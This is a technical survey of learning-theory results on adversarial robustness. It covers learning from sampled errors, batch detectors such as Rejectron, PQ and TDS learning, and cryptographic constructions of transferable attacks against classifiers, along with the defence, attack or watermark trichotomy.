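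Głuch and Urbanke also state a version that does not depend on the VC dimension. Any training procedure can replace the search for a consistent hypothesis if it reaches an error rate of 1/16 on the samples the algorithm gives it. The number of counterexamples is then the number of samples the procedure needs to reach that rate, times a power of log(1/ε). The condition is demanding for a neural network because each training set includes inputs that are hard for the current classifier.

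### What the bound amounts to in numbers

For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, d/ε is 10,000 natural examples. With constants dropped, the proved bound for counterexamples is 10 · log₂⁹(1,000), or about 10 billion. log₂⁹(1/ε) becomes smaller than 1/ε only when ε is below about 2⁻⁵¹, which is less than one error in a quadrillion inputs and too low for anyone to measure.

The algorithm itself needs even more counterexamples. Its limit B depends on a much smaller error rate than ε, so at ε = 0.001, B is 81, about eight times log₂(1/ε). Even if every unstated constant is 1, the learner goes through about 530,000 rounds with 42 samples each and about 1.5 billion counterexamples per sample, for a total of more than 10¹⁶ counterexamples.

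Głuch and Urbanke think the ninth power is an artifact of their proof, and conjecture that the true number is on the order of d · log(1/ε), the same as for the ideal procedure. That would be about 100 counterexamples for d = 10 and ε = 0.001. The practical appeal of the result depends on this conjecture. The NeurIPS version, *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, has the same ninth power and leaves the conjecture open. In April 2026, Braverman and colleagues still cited the theorem as an encouraging result for learners that do not know the distribution, and mentioned no improvement on it.

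Someone has to find the counterexamples, even if only 100 are needed. Angluin noted in 1988 that a learner can replace an equivalence query with a run of natural labelled examples. This amounts to rejection sampling, and at error rate η it takes 1/η examples on average to find each counterexample. Suppose the ideal procedure were possible and used ten counterexamples in each of ten rounds, with the error rate starting at 1 and halving each round. The search would take 10 · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230 natural examples, which is almost exactly d/ε. The separation counts only the learner's queries, and the learner needs fewer of them because the adversary does the searching.

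The same substitution limits how much the bound can be improved. If a learner always needed far fewer than d counterexamples, it could find them by searching natural examples, and would then learn from fewer than d/ε of them on tasks where that is impossible.

In the published version, Głuch and Urbanke also cite 2019 experiments by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, who trained a generative model on each class of images, used it to search for realistic images that a network misclassified, and added those images to the network's training. Głuch and Urbanke repeated some of these experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For most training set sizes, networks trained this way made fewer errors on ordinary test images than networks given standard training or adversarial training on perturbed images. This supports the general claim that training on realistic errors helps a learner.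 It is weak evidence for the theorem, because the search may not produce errors in their natural proportions and the networks do not use the voting algorithm. A generative model may also help simply by supplying extra realistic images.

### Either low error or a deviation

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to security by letting an arbitrary adversary play the teacher. The learner runs the algorithm and treats every input the adversary returns as a random counterexample. They prove that, with probability at least 2/3, either the learner ends up with an error rate of at most ε, or it has submitted some classifier on which the adversary's outputs do not follow the error distribution exactly.

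They then assume the task is too hard for the first outcome to occur. If the adversary's only information about D and the true labelling comes from the natural examples it draws, it and the learner together form a learning algorithm that uses one such example per round. For small enough ε, this is fewer than the d/ε examples some tasks require, so the pair cannot succeed on those tasks. The adversary must therefore have failed to sample errors exactly on at least one classifier. An adversary that knew the true labelling from the start could sample exactly throughout, and the learner would then reach a low error rate.

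In the February 2021 preprint, Głuch and Urbanke suggest that such a deviation would give the defender some structure to exploit. In the published version, they drop this claim, call the adversary "restricted" instead of "strong", and say that the result does not yield a provable defence in real-world settings. This caution is justified, because it takes several steps to get from the existence of a deviation to a detector.

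The theorem sets no minimum size for the deviation. In the preprint, Głuch and Urbanke imagine a minimum but do not prove one. A simple argument gives a tiny one. Let N be the total number of queries. If the adversary's distribution were within 1/(10N) of the error distribution in total variation for every classifier, its answers would match an exact sampler's with probability at least 90%, and the learner's chance of success would fall by at most ten percentage points. So an adversary that lowers the chance by more than this must deviate by more than 1/(10N) somewhere. At ε = 0.001, with N above 10¹⁶, that could mean one unusual answer in 10¹⁷, and the learner sees only about 1.5 billion answers per sample.

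A large deviation from the error distribution may not help a detector either. The theorem compares the adversary's inputs with sampled errors, but a detector has to separate them from natural inputs. When η is 1%, an adversary that returns every natural input unchanged is at a total variation distance of 0.99 from the error distribution, yet no detector can tell its outputs from natural inputs. This adversary does no harm, but the mixing adversary that sends 5% sampled errors does, and it is also far from the error distribution, at a distance of 0.94, and close to D.

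The learner can catch some deviations during training. In the realizable setting, the true labelling fits every genuine counterexample, so at least one hypothesis is always consistent with them. If the learner finds none, the adversary must have returned an input that the submitted classifier had labelled correctly. The learner would probably catch an adversary that passes natural inputs along unchanged, because it would reverse labels that were right. But the test cannot catch an adversary that sends only genuine errors and picks them badly, as the hostile teacher for singletons does.

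Finally, the deviation may occur on a classifier that nobody would deploy. At ε = 0.001, the algorithm submits about 22 million classifiers, and all but about 530,000 of them have some labels reversed on purpose. If most inputs have totals at the limit, reversing their labels produces a classifier that is wrong on most inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the adversary fails to sample exactly on at least one submitted classifier. That could be one of the modified classifiers, even if the adversary samples the final classifier's errors perfectly. The game also requires the adversary to answer every query, and Głuch and Urbanke assume for simplicity that its answers do not depend on earlier rounds. A real attacker could send nothing until the defender had deployed a classifier worth attacking.

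Sampled errors can therefore teach a learner and still look like ordinary inputs to it. Throughout the game, the learner assumes that the adversary's inputs are errors, which lets it correct the labels. A deployed filter isn't told which inputs are errors, so it labels an attack email the same way as any other and learns nothing unless someone reports the mistake. Even then, the reports are a random sample of the errors only if people notice and report every kind of mistake equally often. A user is more likely to report spam in the inbox than to look for a newsletter that the filter hid.

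## The case that a learner can detect sampled errors in batches

In the realizable setting, the true labelling h belongs to the hypothesis class. The learner does not know h, but when a batch arrives, it can search the class for a hypothesis that fits the training data and gives every input in the batch the opposite label from f. If the batch consists of sampled errors, such a hypothesis always exists, because h fits the training data and disagrees with f on every error. If the batch is natural and large enough, very probably none exists, so the learner has reason to raise an alarm when it finds one.

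### The disagreement test

A counting argument shows how rare false alarms are. Suppose the class has VC dimension 10, f belongs to it and fits 10,000 training examples, and a natural batch of 25 inputs arrives. All 10,025 inputs are draws from D, so any 25 of them were equally likely to form the batch. A false alarm requires a hypothesis that differs from f on exactly the 25 batch inputs and agrees with it on the other 10,000. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways. Each pair of labelings differs on one set of inputs, so at most (eN/d)^(2d) sets can arise this way, which here is about 5 × 10⁶⁸. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁴ ways to choose 25 inputs from 10,025, so the probability of a false alarm is below one in a million.

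With a batch of 20, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which is useless. The argument works only if the batch is somewhat larger than 2d. This rules out large neural networks. They can usually fit the training data together with the opposite of f's answers on any batch of realistic size, so the test would raise an alarm every time.

For simple classes, the test can work with very little data. Suppose natural inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is at 0.49 and f puts it at 0.50. The errors of f are the inputs between 0.49 and 0.50, which make up 1% of natural inputs. If the nearest training examples are at 0.485 and 0.505, every cut-off between those two points fits the data. A learner that flags every input between these two examples catches all sampled errors while flagging only 2% of natural inputs, without having to locate the true cut-off.

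A batch of two makes false alarms much rarer. A single cut-off contradicts f on both inputs only if both lie between 0.485 and 0.50 or both lie between 0.50 and 0.505. For natural inputs, this happens with probability 0.015² + 0.005², or one in 4,000.

### Judging one input at a time

Flagging the gap is an instance of an older method that needs no batch. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied classifiers that may abstain, and asked how many inputs a learner can answer at a given accuracy. In perfect selective classification, the learner may never give a wrong answer, so it answers only when all hypotheses that fit the training data agree on the label. Since h is one of these hypotheses, the agreed label is correct. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with showing that no other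 perfect strategy answers more inputs.

No adversary can fool this learner, however it chooses its inputs. The only drawback is that the learner may abstain on natural inputs, and *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes when this is tolerable in a stream that mixes natural inputs with an adversary's. It depends on the star number s of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one labelling and, for each input in the set, another labelling that differs from the first only on that input. If s is finite, the learner abstains on at most about s · log T of T natural inputs. Cut-offs on a line have a star number of 2, so a learner would abstain on at most a few dozen of a million natural inputs.

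Many classes have an infinite star number even when their VC dimension is small. Intervals on a line, for example, have a VC dimension of 2. But starting from the labelling that is −1 everywhere, a short enough interval can change the label of any one input in a finite set without changing the others, so s is infinite. Suppose a learner has seen 10,000 natural inputs, uniform between 0 and 1 and all labelled −1. A short interval around any new input can exclude all of them, so either label for the new input fits the data, and the perfect strategy always abstains. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) points out that El-Yaniv and Wiener's own analysis includes cases like this, where the learner accepts no inputs.

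With a batch, the learner can do much better on the same task. Suppose f answers −1 everywhere, and the true interval has length 0.0001 and lies between two neighbouring training inputs. A sampled error looks unremarkable on its own, because every natural input also falls between two training inputs. But all sampled errors fall between the same two, whereas two natural inputs do so only about once in 5,000 times. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with intervals. If no training example is positive, a learner can guarantee at most k errors on a batch by abstaining wherever more than k test inputs fall between neighbouring training inputs, and answering −1 elsewhere.

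### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any class of finite VC dimension and to arbitrary test inputs. The learner needs an unlabelled batch to notice an adversary that repeats a single error. It also needs the option of abstaining, because an adversary could otherwise send inputs so unlike the training data that the learner could only guess their labels.

The learner starts with n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled inputs, and chooses a tolerance ε. It then proceeds as follows:

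1. It picks a hypothesis f that fits the training examples, and provisionally plans to answer every input with f.
2. It finds the hypothesis c that fits the training examples and contradicts f on as many as possible of the batch inputs it still plans to answer.
3. If these contradictions make up more than a share ε of the batch, it decides to abstain wherever c and f differ, and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

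The adversary may choose the batch after step 1 with full knowledge of f, h and the algorithm. Each return to step 2 removes more than an ε fraction of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The bound on wrong answers follows from the stopping rule. When the learner stops, no hypothesis that fits the training data disagrees with f on answered inputs that make up more than a fraction ε of the batch. Since h fits the training data, f's wrong answers make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. This bound is deterministic and holds for every possible batch.

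The bound on abstentions requires some probability. The learner never abstains on a training input, because f and every c agree there. Natural batch inputs come from the same distribution, so the learner can abstain on many of them only if its rule for abstaining has adapted itself to the particular training sample. The rule is made up of fewer than 1/ε + 1 hypotheses from a class of VC dimension d, which limits how closely it can adapt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a share

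(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

of natural inputs. A smaller ε means fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. For d = 10 and a million training examples, the two bounds are equal at about 2%. Allowing 10% wrong answers brings the bound on abstentions down to about 0.4%. With only 10,000 training examples, the two bounds meet at 17%.

These bounds also mean that Rejectron can detect batches of sampled errors. Because f is wrong on every sampled error, the learner must abstain on at least a fraction 1 − ε of such a batch. In the example with a million training examples, it abstains on at least 98% of a batch of sampled errors and, very probably, on at most about 2% of a natural batch.

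Rejectron needs a million inputs, compared with 25 for the simple disagreement test, because it has to cope with any batch, including one where f is right on most inputs and wrong on a few. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no learner can get the rate of wrong answers on the batch plus the rate of abstentions on natural inputs below the order of √(d/min(q, n)), where q is the size of the batch. For these classes, getting the sum down to 1% with d = 10 takes on the order of d/ε², or 100,000, training examples and as many batch inputs. By comparison, ordinary learning takes about d/ε, or 1,000, training examples to reach an error rate of 1%.

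A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 rare inputs, each with probability 1/100,000 under D, and one common input that accounts for the rest. Ten of the rare inputs have the label +1 and all other inputs have the label −1, but the learner does not know which ten. After 100,000 training examples, it has not seen about 370 of the rare inputs. The adversary fills the batch evenly with rare inputs. If the learner answers −1 on the 370 unseen inputs, it gets about 0.37% of the batch wrong, because about 3.7 of them are positive. If it abstains on all of them, it abstains on 0.37% of natural inputs. If it abstains on half of them, both rates are halved and still add up to 0.37%. Without an adversary, a learner that never abstained would have an error rate of about 0.004%.

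This attack is very different from error sampling because f is right on nearly every input in the batch. An error-sampling adversary would have to send the same three or four positive inputs repeatedly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a version in which the attacker's inputs are independent draws from some distribution Q. They call a class PQ-learnable (P is their name for the natural distribution D) if an efficient learner can push both the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on natural inputs below any desired level. The definition does not limit abstentions on Q, because an attacker may send only inputs that the learner ought to refuse. They show that the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on natural inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. For sampled errors this distance is 1 − η, so the bound allows the learner to refuse nearly all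 of them. The attacker in this version must fix Q before seeing f, but error sampling depends on f, so the guarantee that directly covers it is the one for adversarially chosen batches.

These results assume the realizable setting. If the best hypothesis in the class errs on 1% of both natural and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its rates of wrong answers on test inputs and abstentions on natural inputs both stay below √(0.01/8), or about 3.5%. Rejectron comes close to this limit. Noise therefore weakens the guarantee more than it does in ordinary agnostic learning, where the target would be an error rate close to 1%.

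### The experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. The forest misread 3.6% of new letters and the network 1.3%. For the adversarial test set, they took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel slightly in each. They mixed these with an equal number of natural images. A second test set mixed natural images with capital letters, which the classifiers had never seen.

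The detector, much simpler than Rejectron, was a classifier trained to tell training images from test images, and it rejected any image that looked enough like a test image. At a suitable setting, it rejected few natural letters and left few errors among the images it kept, on both test sets. SelectiveNet is a network with a built-in option to abstain, and it decides without seeing the batch. It did well on the capitals but not on the altered copies. It rejected 21% of natural letters and 24% of the adversarial set. Goldwasser and colleagues report a 77% error rate on that set, which presumably covers only the altered copies, since the other half of the set was natural.

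The results confirm that a learner can detect repetition in a batch. They are weak evidence about sampled errors, because thousands of near-copies of eight images are about the easiest attack to detect this way. A random draw from the network's errors would contain many different misread letters, and detecting those depends on whether they share features that a classifier can learn.

### The cost of the search

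The learner still has to find the hypothesis that contradicts f. For a batch of only sampled errors, this is an ordinary learning problem. Reversing f's labels corrects them, so the learner can add the relabelled batch to its training set and search as usual for a hypothesis that fits all the data. For half-spaces, which label an input by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a cut-off, linear programming quickly finds such a hypothesis or shows that none exists. For other tasks, even this search can be cryptographically hard.

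The search becomes harder when f is right about part of the batch, because some of the reversed labels are then wrong. Rejectron has to find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on data that no hypothesis fits perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an oracle for this search and implement step 2 with a single call to it. They give the oracle the batch with reversed labels and n + 1 copies of every training example, so that one mistake on the training data outweighs any possible gain on the batch. But finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. In earlier work on abstention, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) showed that a learner with noisy data can match the best hypothesis in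 the class wherever it chooses to answer, but they had to approximate their strategy because it requires the same kind of search.

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) found that PQ learning requires somewhat less. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs into those that f labels +1 and those it labels −1. Among the inputs that f labels −1, the errors are exactly those that the true labelling h labels +1, and h labels nearly all natural inputs −1. So h separates errors from natural inputs within each slice. The learner looks for hypotheses that select part of the batch but almost no natural inputs, and abstains on the inputs they select.

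The division is necessary, as an example from Kalai and Kanade shows. They consider half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The natural inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the attacker adds another opposite pair, v and −v. Such a half-space gives opposite points opposite labels, so it cannot separate the natural pair from the attacker's pair. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a half-space can separate those two points.

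The searches in Slice-and-Dice are instances of reliable learning, where the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of mistake and make as few of the other kind as it can. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Both are therefore probably harder than ordinary learning and easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Parities, which depend on whether an odd number of selected bits are 1, are PQ-learnable, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy data. Conjunctions, which require every condition on a list to hold, are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. But an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient way to learn any rule that requires at least one of several conjunctions to hold, and finding such a method has been an open problem for decades.

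### Verdicts on whole batches

A learner might seem to have an easier task if it can only accept or reject a batch as a whole, as in testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced in 2024. A TDS learner must accept when the test inputs come from the natural distribution, and when it accepts, it must return a hypothesis with a low error rate on the test distribution. Because it chooses the hypothesis after seeing the batch, it may also accept an attack and label it correctly.

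If natural inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, efficient TDS learners exist for half-spaces and several other classes, whatever the attacker sends. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this to neural networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, for bounded training distributions that meet a further technical condition. These algorithms avoid the intractable search by making assumptions only about the natural distribution, which the defender can influence or at least study.

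Without such an assumption, judging a whole batch is no easier than judging single inputs. Klivans and colleagues prove that an efficient TDS learner for every natural distribution yields an efficient PQ learner. Suppose the TDS learner accepts batches of q natural inputs noticeably more often than batches of q attack inputs. Replacing the natural inputs with attack inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate over the q replacements, so at least one replacement accounts for at least 1/q of the total drop. Fixing the other inputs in the batch at that step gives a test that distinguishes a single natural input from a single attack input with an advantage on the order of 1/q.

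Klivans and colleagues strengthen this weak test by using it to sort inputs into groups and running the TDS learner again on each group. If the TDS learner rejects a group, it yields another weak test, which they use to sort the group further. If it accepts, it supplies a hypothesis that works for that group. The resulting learner abstains on groups that contain almost only attack inputs and answers on the rest.

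The same result means that the hardness of PQ learning also applies to TDS learning. For half-spaces with no assumption on the natural distribution, reaching error rate ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε half-spaces, and no efficient method is known even for an intersection of two. Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn half-spaces efficiently for any natural distribution if it may ask for the correct labels of inputs of its own choosing before the batch arrives. A defender with human labellers could do this if the labellers can make sense of artificial inputs.

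Głuch and colleagues use Rejectron to build a batch detector that works against attackers with unlimited computing power. The defender draws N = d · log²(d)/ε³ labelled examples, fits a classifier f and publishes it. The defender then asks for a batch of N inputs, runs the remaining steps of Rejectron on it, and raises an alarm if they would abstain on more than 2ε/3 of the batch. With probability at least 1 − ε, these steps abstain on at most ε/2 of a natural batch, so there is no alarm. If an attacker's batch raises no alarm, Rejectron would abstain on at most 2ε/3 of it, and f can be wrong on all of those inputs. Among the inputs Rejectron would answer, f can be wrong on at most another ε/2 of the batch. The total error is below 2ε, which is roughly what a defender would tolerate on natural inputs.

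The defence shows that for classes of bounded VC dimension, no attack can both fool f often and pass as natural. It is efficient only if the defender can efficiently find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, which Głuch and colleagues assume. It also needs a very large batch, with N on the order of 100 million for d = 10 and ε = 1%.

### Small batches and mixed batches

An attacker can avoid these tests by sending few inputs. For a class like the intervals, a learner can't detect a single sampled error, and the bound for the disagreement test is useful only above about 2d inputs. The defender can collect inputs over time and judge them later. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest rerunning an image filter every day to block pictures that passed the first time. However, the collected inputs also include everyone else's, so the sampled errors can be a small share of the batch. Ten among a day's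 10,000 emails make up 0.1%.

The disagreement test weakens as the attacker mixes more natural inputs in with the sampled errors. If sampled errors make up a share m of the batch, h contradicts f on little more than that share, so the learner has to look for hypotheses that contradict f on only part of the batch. Take d = 10 and 10,000 training examples again, with 5% sampled errors in a batch of 3,000. The true labelling then contradicts f on about 150 inputs. In a natural batch of the same size, the probability that some hypothesis fitting the training data contradicts f on more than 120 inputs is below one in a million, by the same counting argument as before. The learner can therefore detect this attack, but it needs 3,000 inputs, compared with 25 for pure error sampling.

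At m = 0.5%, both the batch and the training set have to be slightly more than ten times larger. They grow more slowly than the 1/m² rate for the rule that flagged doubtful emails, where the attack had to be distinguished from chance variation in the number of natural inputs flagged. Hypotheses that fit a large training set contradict f on very few natural inputs, so there is much less chance variation here.

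Computation is the bigger obstacle. When sampled errors make up 5% of a batch, nearly all the reversed labels are wrong, and linear programming no longer finds the half-space the defender is looking for. The guarantees also allow a small share of errors. Rejectron may answer every input in a batch if no more than a share ε of them are errors, and the defence of Głuch and colleagues tolerates error rates of up to about ε by design. An attacker that keeps its share of sampled errors below that level can continue indefinitely, although it then has to submit about 1/ε inputs for each error.

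## The case that efficient learners cannot detect some attacks

Every batch detector described so far has to search the hypothesis class, and for some tasks this search is as hard as breaking an encryption scheme. On such a task, an attacker with modest resources can send inputs that no efficient defender can label correctly or distinguish from natural ones.

### Transferable attacks and adversarial defences

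Gluch and colleagues measure the attacker's and defender's resources by the size of their circuits. They define a learning task as a probability distribution over pairs of D and h. Both parties know this distribution and can draw labelled examples, but they do not know which pair was selected. If only one pair were possible, a circuit could store the answers and the defender would have nothing to learn.

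A transferable attack is a single procedure that produces a batch of inputs without seeing any model. Every defender up to a given size must mislabel at least a certain share of the batch and flag the batch at nearly the same rate as a natural one.

An attacker can easily meet either condition alone. It can fool defenders by sending inputs that D never produces and whose labels are hard to compute, but a defender may notice that the inputs are strange. It can look natural by forwarding a natural batch, but a good classifier labels that batch correctly.

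In an adversarial defence, a defender publishes a flagging rule and a classifier f with a low error rate. Against every attacker up to a given size, either f must label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. Unlike an abstention, a flag does not excuse a wrong answer. The definition sets no limit on how many natural inputs the rule may flag.

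A task could have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. If it has no transferable attack, then for every attack there is some defender that withstands it, but this may be a different defender each time. An adversarial defence is a single defender that withstands all attacks.

### An attack built from public-key encryption

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Encryption has to be random, so that the same bit has many possible ciphertexts. Otherwise, anyone could work out an encrypted bit by encrypting 0 and 1 and checking which result matched the ciphertext. A scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm that knows the public key can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than by guessing.

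Gluch and colleagues use such a scheme to construct a classification task. A natural input has three parts: the public key, a random bit y and an encryption of y. Its label is y. A learner that copies the visible bit has an error rate of zero. For inputs that D never produces, the true label is the decryption of the third part, regardless of the visible bit.

The attacker draws one natural input to obtain the public key. It then tosses two independent coins, y and y′, and sends the key, y′ and an encryption of y. The true label is y, and the visible bit y′ carries no information about it. A defender can beat a coin toss only by learning something about y from the ciphertext, which the encryption prevents. Every efficient defender therefore gets at least half of the attacker's inputs wrong, up to a negligible difference.

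The visible bit has to be random. If the attacker always showed the opposite of the encrypted bit, a defender could reverse every visible bit and be right on the attacker's whole batch. That defender would get every natural input wrong, but the attack would still fail the condition on fooling defenders, which concerns only the attacker's batch.

A defender cannot detect the attack either. The two bits agree in half of the attacker's inputs, and these follow D exactly. Suppose some efficient rule flags the attacker's inputs 2 percentage points more often than natural ones. The whole difference must come from the half where the bits disagree, so the rule must flag those inputs 4 points more often than natural ones. The gap must be at least 4 points for one of the two values of the visible bit. With the visible bit fixed at that value, the rule would distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions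 of 1, contradicting the security of the scheme. Training data does not help, because anyone with the public key can generate labelled natural inputs.

Larger batches do not help either, since the attack works for batches of any polynomial size. This is consistent with Rejectron's protection of any class of bounded VC dimension, because that protection requires a search that cannot be done efficiently here. The class has one labelling for each pair of keys, so if a pair takes 4,000 bits to write down, there are at most 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ labellings and the VC dimension is at most 4,000. A learner with unlimited computing power could therefore use Rejectron with a finite amount of data. But an efficient search would expose the attack, and the encryption rules out any efficient way to expose it.

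Gluch and colleagues can also add this weakness to any other classification task. They attach a public key and an encryption of 0 to every natural input x, and leave its label h(x) unchanged. If the ciphertext decrypts to 1, the true label is the opposite of h(x). The attacker replaces the ciphertext in a natural input with an encryption of a random bit. The extended task is learnable exactly when the original is, but every efficient defender gets about half of the attacker's inputs wrong, however simple h is.

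### How this attacker differs from an error-sampling adversary

The classifier that copies the visible bit is wrong only when the two bits differ. This has probability zero under D, so the classifier makes no natural errors and there is no error distribution to sample. The attacker's distribution imitates D only in the computational sense. Half of the attacker's inputs are ones that D never produces, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2. A defender with the secret key would detect the attack by finding a single input whose bits differ, and the probability that a batch of 20 contains no such input is about one in a million.

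A small change to the task makes the argument apply to sampled errors. Suppose the label is still the encrypted bit, but the visible bit of a natural input differs from it 1% of the time. An efficient learner can do no better than copy the visible bit, which gives an error rate of 1%. A sampled error is then an input whose two bits differ. By the same argument as before, no efficient detector can tell such inputs from natural ones, singly or in batches. The defender knows that the two bits differ in every error, but cannot use this to detect errors without the secret key. Głuch and Urbanke's assumption that sampled errors look like ordinary inputs is therefore true of this task, as long as the learner's computation is limited.

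The theorem that a learner can learn from sampled errors still holds here, because it concerns the number of queries, not the amount of computation. The learner would have to find a hypothesis that fits all its counterexamples, and no efficient learner can do this well enough to bring the error rate noticeably below 1%.

### An attacker with fewer resources than the defender

An earlier construction, in the 2024 paper by Głuch and colleagues, uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data and get the encrypted result. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the natural inputs and their labels are readable, and the other half are encrypted. A learner can train on the readable half and run its classifier on the encrypted half without decrypting it.

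The attacker uses about 1/ε examples to find where the line meets the circle, to within about ε. Half of the time, it then picks a random point near this boundary and sends it encrypted. The rest of the time, it sends a natural readable point, so the share of encrypted inputs is the same as in D. Because encryption hides which point was sent, an efficient defender cannot see that the attacker favours the boundary.

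The defender has a budget on the order of 1/ε², enough to reach an error rate of about 10ε², or 0.1% if ε is 1%. But its errors lie near the boundary, where the attacker concentrates its encrypted inputs. The defender gets about a tenth of these wrong, or 5% of the whole batch, which is 50 times its error rate on natural inputs. The attacker needs less computation than the defender because it only has to know roughly where the difficult points are, not label them.

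This attacker comes closer to sampling errors, because D does produce encrypted points near the boundary, though rarely. If the attacker's band covers all the points that the defender gets wrong, the errors the attacker causes among encrypted inputs occur in their natural proportions. The attacker mixes these errors with many inputs that the defender labels correctly, much like an adversary that hides sampled errors among natural inputs.

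The public-key construction improves on this one in two ways. First, it uses a strict classification task, whereas the circle task is not strictly one because an encrypted label has many valid ciphertexts. Second, it assumes only public-key encryption, which is a weaker assumption than fully homomorphic encryption. Gluch and colleagues point out that no black-box construction can produce fully homomorphic encryption from public-key encryption.

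### Watermark, defence or attack

These are particular tasks, but the 2024 paper by Głuch and colleagues also has a theorem that every learnable classification task admits at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence and a watermark.

A watermark lets the person who trained a classifier prove that a copy is theirs. The owner publishes a classifier with a hidden weakness (a backdoor) and later sends suspected copiers natural-looking queries that exploit it. Someone who has trained a separate classifier with as many resources as the owner used can answer most of the queries correctly. A copier who has far fewer resources and only the published classifier to build on gets more than a set share of the queries wrong and cannot tell that they are a test.

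Gluch and colleagues later showed that the watermark case is unnecessary at the same resource gap, because a watermark can serve as a transferable attack against the same defenders. They also proved directly that, for any classification task that circuits of size somewhat below √S can learn, there is either a transferable attack of size about S that works against all defenders smaller than about √S, or a defence of size about S that works against all attackers smaller than about √S. If S is a trillion gates, the opponents have up to about a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

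The proof uses a game in which one player chooses an attacker circuit and the other a defender circuit, each with at most about √S gates. The defending player's score is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly, plus the rate at which it flags the attacker's inputs, minus the rate at which it flags natural ones. The attacking player tries to minimize this score. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value that each player can guarantee on average by choosing a circuit at random from a suitable distribution.

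The best mixture might involve a huge number of circuits, but Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a small sample of them does nearly as well. The sample's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the opponent has. There are roughly 2 to the power s log s circuits with s gates, so a player needs a sample of about s log s circuits. A single circuit that contains the whole sample has about s² gates, up to logarithmic factors, which is why the gap is quadratic.

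If the value of the game is low, the attacking player's mixture keeps both accuracy and flag-rate difference low for every small defender, so it is a transferable attack.

If the value is high, the defending player has a good mixture but must still publish a classifier. It publishes an ordinary classifier f with a low error rate and secretly tosses a coin to choose between two flagging rules. One rule uses the mixture's flags, and the other flags any input that the mixture and f label differently. If the mixture's flags do not expose an attack, its labels must be mostly right, so if f errs often, it must often disagree with the mixture. Attackers in the game see nothing, but the proof must also cover attackers who have seen f. Since training f takes little compute, a slightly larger attacker can train such a classifier itself, and the game already includes this attacker.

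The proof shows that a suitable circuit exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the game has far too many strategies to list. Głuch and colleagues draw from their version of the theorem the rule of thumb that, if a defence exists against an attacker with budget T, a defender with a budget of about T² can build one. They add that a failed procedure with budget T² is evidence of a transferable attack. This evidence is weak because, without a practical way to find the circuit, the procedure may have missed a defence that exists.

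The guarantees are also weak in numbers, though much better than before. Gluch and colleagues compare the two proofs at two settings:

| Proof | Attack: defenders err on at least | Attack: flag rates differ by less than | Defence: f errs on less than | Or else flag rates differ by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21% | 58 points | 92% | 0.05 points |
| Later | 21% | 2 points | 54% | 0.1 points |
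| 2024 | 10% | 80 points | 44% | 0.0005 points |
| Later | 10% | 1 point | 25% | 0.005 points |

In the 2024 proof, a single number c governs both outcomes. The attack fools defenders on a share c of its inputs, but the rate at which they flag its inputs may differ from the rate for natural inputs by up to 1 − 2c, so they might easily notice the attack when c is small. The defence allows f to err on a little over 4c of an attacker's inputs, so it guarantees almost nothing when c is near 1/4. The later proof adjusts the two outcomes separately, and an attack whose flag rate is within 1 or 2 percentage points of the natural rate looks natural.

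The defence is still weak. At the first setting, f may get 54% of an attacker's inputs wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it gets more wrong, the defender is guaranteed only a 0.1 percentage point difference in flag rates, and needs on the order of a million inputs to tell that from chance. At the second setting, the difference is 0.005 percentage points, and the defender needs about 400 million inputs. The result also guarantees only that at least one of the two outcomes holds for half or more of all input lengths in the long run.

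Gluch and colleagues describe the result as good news either way, because a defender can use the defence or, if there is an attack instead, stop looking for one. But the attack justifies stopping only for defenders smaller than about √S facing attackers of size about S. For example, an attack that takes a trillion gates does not rule out a defence against attackers limited to a million gates.

### What a transferable attack implies about the task

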